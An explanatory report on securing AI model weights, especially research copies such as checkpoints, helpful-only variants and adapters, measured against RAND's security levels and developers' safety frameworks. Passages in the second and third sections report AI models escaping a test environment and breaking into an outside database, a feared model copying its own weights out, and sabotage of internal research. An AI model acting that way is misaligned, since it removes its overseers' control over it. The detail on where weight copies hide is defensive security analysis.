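# Securing research checkpoints and internal copies of AI models

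## Model weights, who might take them, and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and keep these open-weight models. Others keep the weights of their closed models on machines they control and sell access through an online service, but a model stays closed only as long as nobody takes a copy of its weights.

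The production weights, the copies that serve customers, are a small part of what a developer has to guard. Research produces many other copies, often terabytes each. During training, engineers save the model's state at intervals as checkpoints, each of which someone could load and run as a model. Researchers make a fine-tune by training an existing model further, for instance to improve it at a particular task. A helpful-only model is an internal variant trained to follow instructions without the released model's refusals. Safety teams use these variants to measure what a model can do, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question is little evidence of whether the model could answer it. Below, "research copy" means any copy of a model's weights other than the production ones.

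### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best models of its day, is very expensive. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs, along with the data collection and algorithmic work. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would probably pay more than that, lacking a large provider's economies of scale, but even several times the price would be trivial next to the cost of training. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training began. This is little enough information for an engineer to memorise,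 and RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights gains its capabilities and also escapes the developer's rules. The developer of a closed model usually trains refusals into the weights and also runs filters and monitoring around the service, so that it can notice misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because those models run on a system it oversees. A thief can run a stolen copy without that monitoring.

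A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but someone who holds the weights can remove them in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper that cites the UK AI Security Institute on this point. The paper also notes that theft is not the only way to remove a model's refusals, since researchers showed in 2024 that the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning its developer offered to customers. However, a provider that hosts the altered model can still inspect the training examples, watch the account and shut it down, whereas a developer whose weights have been stolen can do none of these things.

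A developer cannot get stolen weights back. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not even notice the theft. The thief can make more copies and pass them on, and the developer has no way to disable them remotely. Developers of open-weight models already face this loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warns that a provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere once others hold the weights. Open-weight developers have at least chosen this, and may have tested their models with release in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that stolen closed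 weights would bring similar risks, potentially with none of the mitigations, and that they are attractive to steal because closed models are more capable on average.

The harm from stolen weights depends on the model. The developer would lose commercially, and its government might lose strategically. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says theft could erase years of technological lead and intensify the race between rivals. For everyone else, the worry is misuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on internal models, names accelerated cyberattacks and novel pandemics as the severe cases, though the pandemic risk depends on a jump in biological capability that the commentary calls plausible within six to twelve months.

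RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had leaked permanently once and perhaps twice, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two counts probably differ because weights can leak without a break-in. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

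### Why an internal copy can matter as much as the released one

Internal copies of a model are also targets for theft. They may be newer than anything on sale, and they may lack refusals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, got out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Nobody stole a model, and most of the discussion since has concerned how the models behaved. The incident is relevant to the security of weights because a research environment held both a copy with its guardrails off and a copy stronger than the product.

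A model's newness is probably more useful to a thief than its lack of refusals. If training on a few dozen examples removes the refusals, stealing a helpful-only copy saves a competent thief very little work. The lack of refusals matters more to someone who can use the model but can't copy or retrain it. An employee who can send questions to a helpful-only variant already has an unrestricted model, and Transformer reports that one of the biggest worries about internal use is what people with that sort of privileged access might do.

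Research copies may also be easier to reach. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as one route for stealing weights, and warns that such copies can undo otherwise comprehensive security. An attacker who finds the production servers well defended can look for the same weights, or the next model's, in a researcher's working directory. RAND accordingly names the research environment as one of five places where developers have to protect their models, along with training, internal use, the public service and installations run by other organisations. Research here means work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, and excludes experiments on small ones. That exclusion is sensible because much of what a laboratory saves would be of little use to anyone, and a checkpoint from the first days of a training run may be no more useful to a thief than a model anyone can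 download.

### Who might take the weights

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and assumed that each class can do everything the classes below it can. The first class includes amateurs and more experienced hackers who try the same attack on everybody. The second is professional opportunists, who will put moderate effort into a target but move on if it resists. The third includes criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders. The last two consist mostly of states. The fourth covers the standard operations of the leading cyber-capable institutions, which can mount more than a hundred a year, and the fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

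A press release from RAND (2024) estimates, for example, that an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of discovering and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the best-resourced state has a more than 80 percent chance. RAND interviewed some thirty specialists, asked them how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, and took a rough centre of their answers. The experts agreed much more closely about the weaker attackers than about states, so the estimates for states are less reliable.

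An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it or is careless with it. Insiders need separate attention here because everyone who works with research copies has such access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop or account in effect becomes an insider, and defences against disloyal staff also work against this kind of attack.

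A recent prosecution makes it harder to treat hostile insiders at AI companies as purely theoretical. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device that the company found on September 30 behind a television in an executive conference room. The company fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet tested the allegations, and they concern conversations, so the case is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way.

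RAND's five classes describe people and institutions, but some researchers would now add the model itself. Transformer describes the fear that a capable model could escape its test environment and copy its own weights to a server outside the company's control. A safeguard that stops a person from moving large files out of a network should also hinder a model that tries to do so, though the model can try from inside the systems researchers use to run it.

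### The scale from SL1 to SL5

RAND's report, published on May 30, 2024, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system should be able to withstand, and has a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum needed. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds for weights |
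|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Sensitive data stays inside the organisation, behind access control and with a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights sit only on servers, never on local devices, and the organisation monitors copies across its network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Storage is central and restricted, and staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
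| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Storage is isolated, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for research copies. RAND excludes insiders from the threats SL2 is meant to stop, but describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that secures its research cluster to SL2 has therefore done much less to protect it from its own staff than from outsiders. RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs at SL3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

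RAND worded the top level more cautiously than the others. It wrote that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. Since then, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have published a first revision of a standard for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has set out an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities. That architecture protects trained models while they answer queries, a more uniform activity than research, where people keep changing the model. RAND then published a detailed set of 262 controls for SL3 in August 2026, in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026).

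RAND offered its 2024 benchmarks as guidelines, not as a compliance regime. The scale measures protection, but deciding which level a given model needs takes a separate judgement about what the model could do in the wrong hands.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would mean adequate protection against criminals and insiders but not against stronger attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, finds that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public security commitments. Outsiders can't easily check either account. RAND defined the levels for systems, so a single grade for a whole company also hides the differences between its systems, which matter most here. A company's production servers may well merit SL3 while a fine-tune of the same model, on a shared disk that nobody has reviewed, merits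 SL1.

Securing weights begins with an inventory, because a developer cannot restrict access to copies it does not know about. Even at SL2, RAND asks organisations to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which it treats as a prerequisite for many other controls. Once a developer has found its copies, it can grade each one by the harm its theft would do, restrict who can access it and how, log every use, and test these protections, preferably by having someone try to steal a copy.

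## How research multiplies copies of a model

To make that inventory, a developer has to know where copies come from. The simplest way to find out is to follow one model from the start of training to release and note every point at which a person or program writes its weights to disk. This section uses the example of a model with one trillion parameters, or learned numbers. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the training of Ling-1T, an openly published model of that size, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training software, includes tests on an internal model twice as large. Developers commonly use BF16, a number format that takes two bytes per parameter, so one copy of the example model's weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB).

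Most developers who document how often they save checkpoints also publish their models, so the schedules below come mainly from open models. Developers of closed models also have to recover from crashes and run similar experiments, so they probably save about as often. They have less reason to keep old checkpoints, since outside researchers don't expect to use them.

### What a checkpoint contains

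Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches the model to predict text. The training software repeatedly feeds in a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly. A large run keeps hundreds or thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) busy for weeks, and one broken machine can stop it, so the software saves a checkpoint at intervals and restarts from the latest one after a failure.

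A checkpoint that can restart a run is several times larger than the weights alone. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, usually keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (which set the direction of each adjustment) and one of their squares. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, save the weights and both averages at four bytes per number, or 12 bytes per parameter. Their checkpoint of a 167-billion-parameter model takes about 2 TB, and the weights are a third of that. Other software adds a two-byte (BF16) copy of the weights, for a total of 14 bytes, which is why *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at seven or more times the size of the BF16 model. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter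 model, which is also 14 bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model would therefore take 12 to 14 TB.

A thief doesn't need most of the data in a checkpoint. The optimizer's averages are useful only for continuing the training run smoothly. The software that Tao and colleagues describe rebuilds the two-byte weights from the four-byte ones whenever it loads a checkpoint to resume training. Anyone who can read a 12 TB checkpoint could do the same conversion and copy only 2 TB.

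Checkpoints are also harder to find than their size suggests, because each GPU usually writes its own piece. When Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model family, the pieces ranged from 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Searching a cluster for single 2 TB files would miss a checkpoint saved this way.

### How often developers save, and what they keep

Even a small project can leave checkpoints in several places. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a Tamil language model on one rented server over about six days in October 2026. A script on another machine fetched the newest checkpoint, about 33 GB, roughly every two hours. A second process archived a copy to a local disk every 10,000 steps and at the end of each training stage. These copies were a sensible precaution, since the team could otherwise have lost the run if the rented server had failed.

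The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, has left the fullest record of its checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model are about 4 billion training tokens apart. Ai2's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives 4 million tokens per step for that model, so the interval is about 1,000 steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in the first stage of training, 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third. At one save per 1,000 steps, that is roughly 1,470 checkpoints, or about 20 TB of weights at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 GB for the final model.

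Other models have far fewer published checkpoints. Apertus-8B, a model of similar size, has one for about every 210 billion tokens, or around 70 over its 15 trillion tokens of training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that Ai2 published 267 for an earlier, smaller OLMo model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports 154 for each model in the older Pythia family. These counts include only published checkpoints, and a developer may have saved more often and deleted the rest.

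Recovery after a crash needs only the last checkpoint or two, but developers have several reasons to keep older ones:

- **Debugging.** Meta's engineers saved Llama 3 for "recovery and debugging", and tracing a fault may mean going back well before the latest save.
- **Merging.** The Ling-1T team did without the usual gradual reduction of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the end of training. They took a weighted average of a series of saved checkpoints instead, so they had to keep the whole series until they had made the final model.
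- **Choosing the release.** *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose training ran to step 5,184, while the published version came from a routine save at step 5,161.
- **Branching.** Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes taking a checkpoint from the middle of the main run, for example after 7 trillion tokens, and continuing from it with different mixtures of data. Each such branch produces checkpoints of its own.

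Storage cost and lost time are reasons to save fewer checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a training step that normally took about 735 seconds but took 965 when it included a checkpoint save. It recommends saving less often and using a setting that keeps only the two latest checkpoints. *XLM* (2025), a training library, can automatically keep only milestone checkpoints, but it also saves an extra one when a run crashes.

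The person who starts a run often decides whether to apply such a limit. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition project that set a separate limit for each run on the number of checkpoints to keep. After two of their own small training runs collapsed, the researchers who counted Pythia's checkpoints left them out of every result but kept them on disk. Those two models are harmless, but the same habit on a large cluster leaves terabytes of unused checkpoints that nobody has chosen to delete.

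### Copies made after pretraining

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fix this in post-training, a series of shorter stages. The model trains on example answers in supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of better and worse answers in preference training, and on rewards for its own attempts in reinforcement learning. Each stage usually produces a complete model the same size as the one it started from. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists five separate models in the chain behind one small OLMo 2 model, from the pretrained base to the version for users. Some open developers routinely publish the model from each stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a separate repository for each post-training stage.

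There are more unsuccessful candidates than this chain suggests. For supervised fine-tuning, the *Olmo 3* team tried four learning rates in parallel, with 256 GPUs for each, and then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. They ran a similar sweep for preference training. The rejected candidates share a base model and data with the one the team kept, so they are probably almost as useful to a thief. Post-training can also continue after a release. Ai2 extended its best reinforcement-learning run by 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1, and during that time its newest checkpoints were ahead of the published model.

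Reinforcement learning can produce especially many checkpoints. The published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model are 60 steps apart. OpenPipe's *Deleting Checkpoints*, a documentation page for a reinforcement-learning tool, warns that a run can last thousands of steps and that each step generates a new checkpoint. The tool can delete all but the best and the latest, but only at the user's request.

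Safety work adds copies that a product team would not make. The best documented are helpful-only models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes helpful-only snapshots alongside the standard model during training. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols, and also tested helpful-only variants on safeguard evasion and influence operations. A developer that repeats such tests during training needs a new helpful-only copy each time, and all of these copies may exist before the developer announces the model. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally six weeks before the announcement.

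Safety researchers also train models to misbehave on purpose, for instance to deceive users or sabotage a task, to check whether their monitoring catches it. Other studies need a series of snapshots to see when a behaviour first appears. One example is cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of checkpoints for studying when a model starts to remark that someone is testing it. The researchers repeated the first 100 steps of Ai2's fine-tuning recipe on a 32-billion-parameter model and saved all the weights at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. At two bytes per parameter, these five copies take up 320 GB, and the step-0 copy should be a duplicate of the starting model.

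### Why adapters are small

Many experiments produce an adapter instead of a complete model, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, producing *m* × *n* new numbers. LoRA leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, one *m* × *r* and one *r* × *n*, whose product is added to the original when the model runs. The adapter contains only *r* × (*m* + *n*) numbers. If *m* and *n* are both 4,096 and *r*, the rank, is 16, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

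The size of the whole adapter depends on the rank, the width of the matrices and how many of them the researcher adapts. Adapting two matrices per layer at rank 8, in a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,000, produces 768,000 numbers, or 1.5 MB at two bytes each. Adapting four matrices per layer at rank 64, in a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, produces 512 million numbers, or about 1 GB. OpenPipe, a vendor, reports 80 to 150 MB for most runs with its tool, but its customers probably work with models much smaller than a trillion parameters.

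Smaller files are easier to steal. Over a connection that moves 100 MB per second, the 2 TB base model takes about five and a half hours to transfer, while a 150 MB adapter takes a second and a half. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, can make transferring the base model slow and conspicuous, but it will not stop the transfer of an adapter unless it is so tight that staff can hardly work. An adapter also fits easily on a phone.

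An adapter is useless without its base model, which is the main protection for adapters of closed models. If the base model has open weights, someone who steals the adapter can run the whole fine-tuned model. HCAI-Lab, for example, published a grid of adapters from its experiments on making a model forget things. It notes that running one takes only two files besides the base model, Olmo 3, which anyone can download.

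If someone has already stolen a closed base model, stealing each later adapter for it brings their copy up to date without another 2 TB transfer. Adapters that teach the model a new skill are a greater loss than those that remove refusals, since a thief who has the base can remove refusals without help. This exposure ends when the developer moves to a new base model, because an adapter works only with the base it was trained on.

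A researcher can also merge an adapter into the base weights and save the result, either to run the fine-tune faster or to share it with a colleague who does not want to handle two parts. This creates another 2 TB copy, and its name may not show which model it came from.

### Copies for testing, speed and safekeeping

Researchers often convert a checkpoint before testing it, because the format that suits training differs from the one that suits answering questions. The Agaram team converted intermediate checkpoints to the Hugging Face format and evaluated them on different machines from the one used for training. The Kenyan speech project exported its chosen checkpoint as a standalone file before the final test. Both conversions left the original in place and created a second copy.

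Compression produces smaller copies of a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. This loses some accuracy but lets the model run on cheaper hardware. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats versions in FP8 and NVFP4, formats of eight and four bits, as separate checkpoints because they can fit on smaller machines. The trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter and 500 GB at half a byte. A four-bit copy therefore takes about a quarter as long to steal as a BF16 one, although a thief with access to a large copy and some computing power could compress it before sending it out.

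Software makes many of the remaining copies automatically. Loading 2 TB over a network is slow, so a server that runs a model often keeps the files on its own disks for next time. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a system that does this using several layers of storage inside each GPU server. The weights may therefore remain on every machine that has recently run the model, even after the evaluation that needed them is over.

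Saving a checkpoint can leave a temporary copy in the same way. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes software that writes each checkpoint to the training machine's local disk, then uploads it to remote storage in the background, and deletes the local copy when the job's container (an isolated software environment) shuts down. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) keeps the temporary copy in main memory instead, with enough room on each machine for its share of about one full checkpoint. These copies are designed to be short-lived, so a developer mainly needs to confirm that the deletion works.

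Mistakes leave copies that can be harder to find. *What Broke & Why* describes a case where a path inside a container appears to lead to shared storage but actually leads to the container's own disk. A 152 GB download seemed to succeed, yet the next container could not see it. The obvious response is to download the model again, but a sweep of the shared storage would then find only the new copy and miss the one left on the machine that ran the first container. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for users of shared computing clusters, recommends automatically cleaning up temporary files, mainly because they exhaust storage quotas.

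Backups are the most deliberate copies on this list, and they are often stored farthest from the systems that produced them. They tend to outlast the original, so a team that deletes a checkpoint from its working storage still has the model until it also deletes the backup.

### Counting the copies of one model

Suppose the pretraining run lasts 50,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. It leaves 100 checkpoints, which hold 200 TB of weights. If the checkpoints also include optimizer state, at 12 bytes per parameter in total, they take up 1,200 TB.

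The numbers for the rest of the project are assumptions, guided by published practice where it exists. Researchers start five branches from the main run and keep two checkpoints of each. The post-training team tries four learning rates in supervised fine-tuning, as Ai2 did, and four more in preference training. One reinforcement-learning run of 1,000 steps saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. The safety team makes five helpful-only snapshots and five misbehaving models at full size. Evaluators convert 20 checkpoints, 30 servers each cache a copy, and an archive receives one pretraining checkpoint per 10,000 steps, as in the Agaram project. Researchers across the company make 200 adapters of up to 1 GB each. The count excludes production copies.

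| Kind of copy | Size of each | Where it usually sits | Who makes it | Did anyone decide to keep it? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic pretraining checkpoint | 2 TB (12–14 TB with optimizer state) | Shared cluster storage | Training software, on a schedule | Someone chose the interval, often without a deletion date | 100 |
| Branch from the main run | 2 TB (12–14 TB with optimizer state) | A team's project directory | Researchers comparing data or methods | For the length of the experiment | 10 |
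| Fine-tuning candidate | 2 TB | Post-training team's storage | Post-training team | Yes for the winner, rarely for the others | 8 |
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | 2 TB | Post-training team's storage | Training software | Only if someone set a limit | 20 |
| Helpful-only snapshot | 2 TB | Safety team's storage, test servers | Training or safety team | Yes, for planned tests | 5 |
| Deliberately misbehaving model | 2 TB, or an adapter | Safety team's storage | Safety researchers | For the length of the study | 5 |
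| Compressed version | 0.5–1 TB | Servers that run the model | Engineers preparing it for use | Usually | 2 |
| Evaluation copy | 2 TB | Test servers | Conversion scripts | Rarely | 20 |
| Cache on a cluster machine | 2 TB | Local disks of GPU servers | Loading software | No | 30 |
| Backup | 2 TB (12–14 TB with optimizer state) | Separate storage | Archiving script | Yes | 5 |
| **All complete models** | **about 408 TB of weights** | | | | **205** |
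| Adapter | 1 MB–1 GB | Project directories, sometimes laptops | Any researcher | Rarely | 200 |

The total is 205 complete copies of the weights and 200 adapters. If the periodic checkpoints and their backups include optimizer state, storage rises from about 408 TB to nearly 1,500 TB. These copies deserve different levels of protection because their value to a thief varies greatly.

The assumed length of the run is the figure most likely to be too low. Tao and colleagues processed about 67 million tokens per step in speed tests of a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. At that rate, 50,000 steps would cover 3.4 trillion tokens, but the Ling-1T team pretrained on 20 trillion. Covering 20 trillion would take about 298,000 steps, and saving a checkpoint every 500 steps would leave nearly 600 checkpoints, or 1,200 TB of weights alone.

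Deletion is the most effective way to reduce this part of the total. If the developer in the example kept only the two latest pretraining checkpoints, the number of complete copies would fall from 205 to 107, and one person could make that change in the settings of one run. The remaining copies are spread across several teams and a lot of automated software, so a developer would have to find them one system at a time.

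## Whether existing standards, company policies and laws cover research copies

Whether a developer must find its research copies depends on the wording of a few standards, company policies and laws. Most do not mention checkpoints, helpful-only variants or adapters, so these are protected only if general terms such as "model", "weights" or "lifecycle" include them. Protection may also depend on how capable the model is or how much computing power went into it. A rule can also cover every copy but ignore the risk from employees, who are closest to research copies.

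### RAND's levels and RAND's inventory control

RAND's 2024 security levels have the widest reach. They apply to a model's weights whether or not the copy serves customers, and from SL2 upward they require central storage of all copies. They exclude models "whose weights are not deemed critical to secure". RAND gave danger to public safety as one reason to treat weights as critical, and suggested that developers might apply the protections by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. This default would matter a great deal in research, where people probably make fine-tunes faster than anyone can test them, because it would protect each new fine-tune until somebody shows that it is harmless.

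RAND also made two assumptions that fit production copies better than research ones. It assumed that weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and that customers need constant online access to the model, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A 150 MB adapter is far smaller, so measures that rely on file size do little to protect it. No customer needs to query a stored checkpoint, so the developer can isolate it more strictly than the product.

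In a separate tool that lists security controls for AI systems, RAND has a narrower rule, telling developers to "maintain a centralized inventory for production ML models with governance and access control". The neighbouring controls are not limited to production models. They include encrypting "model weights", restricting access by role, keeping weights off local devices, and securing the systems "generating and storing model weights". The word "production" probably appears because the list is under the heading "Deploy".

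If the inventory control is read literally, a developer could satisfy it by listing only the released model and none of the 205 complete research copies in the previous section's example. That would also weaken the neighbouring controls, which depend on a complete inventory. A developer that uses the tool should therefore ignore the word "production". None of the tool's controls for weights depends on a capability threshold, and none names insiders as the threat, although limiting access by role also hinders insiders.

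### When company frameworks start to protect a model

In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the protections it will add when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one at the time. The promised protections usually include securing the model's weights, so how a developer treats a research copy depends heavily on the capability of the model it came from.

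Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is unusually explicit that the company's security standards should protect models "throughout their lifecycle, from development to deployment", which includes checkpoints. Every model had to meet a baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic also promised to apply ASL-3 to any model it could not show was safely below these thresholds.

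A model could require ASL-3 during training. If the standard was not yet in place, Anthropic said it would compare the model with one that already required ASL-3, and pause training if the new model was as capable. The thresholds also applied to helpful-only variants. Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the weights or get around the refusals, so it tested models without their safety training. A helpful-only copy therefore belongs at the same level as the model it came from.

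Anthropic's policy covered fine-tunes less well. It required a new full assessment when a model became "notably more capable", which meant either a gain equivalent to four times the training compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If a safety team took a model just below the weapons threshold and trained an adapter on virology data to see how dangerous the model could become, the result might cross the threshold, but a single adapter would meet neither condition. The original tests left some margin for later fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a new assessment, but someone would have to tell the officer about the adapter.

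Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and no longer lists the controls that future models will need. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that pass the weapons threshold, and sets out more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The policy never mentions saved checkpoints or fine-tunes, but its thresholds cover "AI systems" with certain abilities, so a late checkpoint with those abilities should count.

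The Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months cover less than the policy as a whole. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only if that model could pose risks from misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful aims of its own) or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A stored checkpoint is not deployed, so the reports do not cover it. They might also leave out a helpful-only variant whose added danger is that someone could misuse it to make weapons, because the test for internal models does not include weapons risks.

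OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, concentrates on "future models more capable than those we have today". It requires stricter security once a model reaches a "High" capability level. At the next level, "Critical", the controls must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI releases the model. Checkpoints of a Critical model are therefore covered, but a fine-tune of a weaker model is covered only if someone notices what it can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary written for the EU's code of practice, covers cybersecurity for "models covered under" the EU AI Act. OpenAI also counts staff among the threats, and Delaney and colleagues quote its statement that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external".

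Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which Delaney and colleagues cite, also ties its security recommendations to capability levels and states them using RAND's scale. Some of its other measures are for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model could well escape its developer's control. This wording refers to models in use, so it would not cover an unused checkpoint.

Meta and xAI have made more general promises. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 allowed only a small group of staff to access the models it rated most dangerous, with protection against hacking and theft. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 set a goal of stopping motivated attackers without state backing. Both documents predate SB 53, the California law discussed below, which has since required large developers to publish a framework, so newer versions may exist.

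### The insiders Anthropic left out

In 2025, Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but in a footnote it excluded those who matter most for research copies. It promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from someone with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders, who had permanent access to such systems or could request temporary access, out of scope.

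The definitions of "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders depend entirely on access, although the labels suggest a difference in skill. A receptionist who is an excellent hacker is a basic insider, while a new researcher who can apply for an hour on a machine that holds weights is a sophisticated one. Almost everyone who makes research copies is a sophisticated insider and so falls into the excluded group.

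Tighter access rules alone would not change this. In a set of non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said it would replace permanent high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that requires a colleague's approval. This should make theft harder, but a researcher who can request temporary access is still a sophisticated insider, so the excluded group shrinks only if fewer people can request it.

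Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, also widened the exclusion. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a government. That same month, the company put ASL-3 into force, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under it.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals) a more likely cause of this than theft, and said that only a relatively small number of employees could steal a model. For automated research, it argued that the main danger is a model sabotaging work inside the company, which can happen without anyone stealing weights.

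The argument about weapons works if the thief keeps the model or shares it with a few people. It is weaker if one employee posts the weights online, because anyone can then run the model without safeguards, so the number of employees who could do this matters less than whether one of them would. Developers also cannot recall leaked weights the way they can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic could reply that such a leak is improbable, and no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, which gives that reply some support. The argument about automated research is sounder on sabotage, but it barely covers the risk from a rival or a state that would like its own automated researcher. Anthropic left protection against theft by states to a higher threshold.

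Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 standard therefore leaves out people whom RAND's SL3 covers, despite the similar names. RAND treats reducing how many people have authorised access to weights as a critical part of the defence. A company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 in its research environment.

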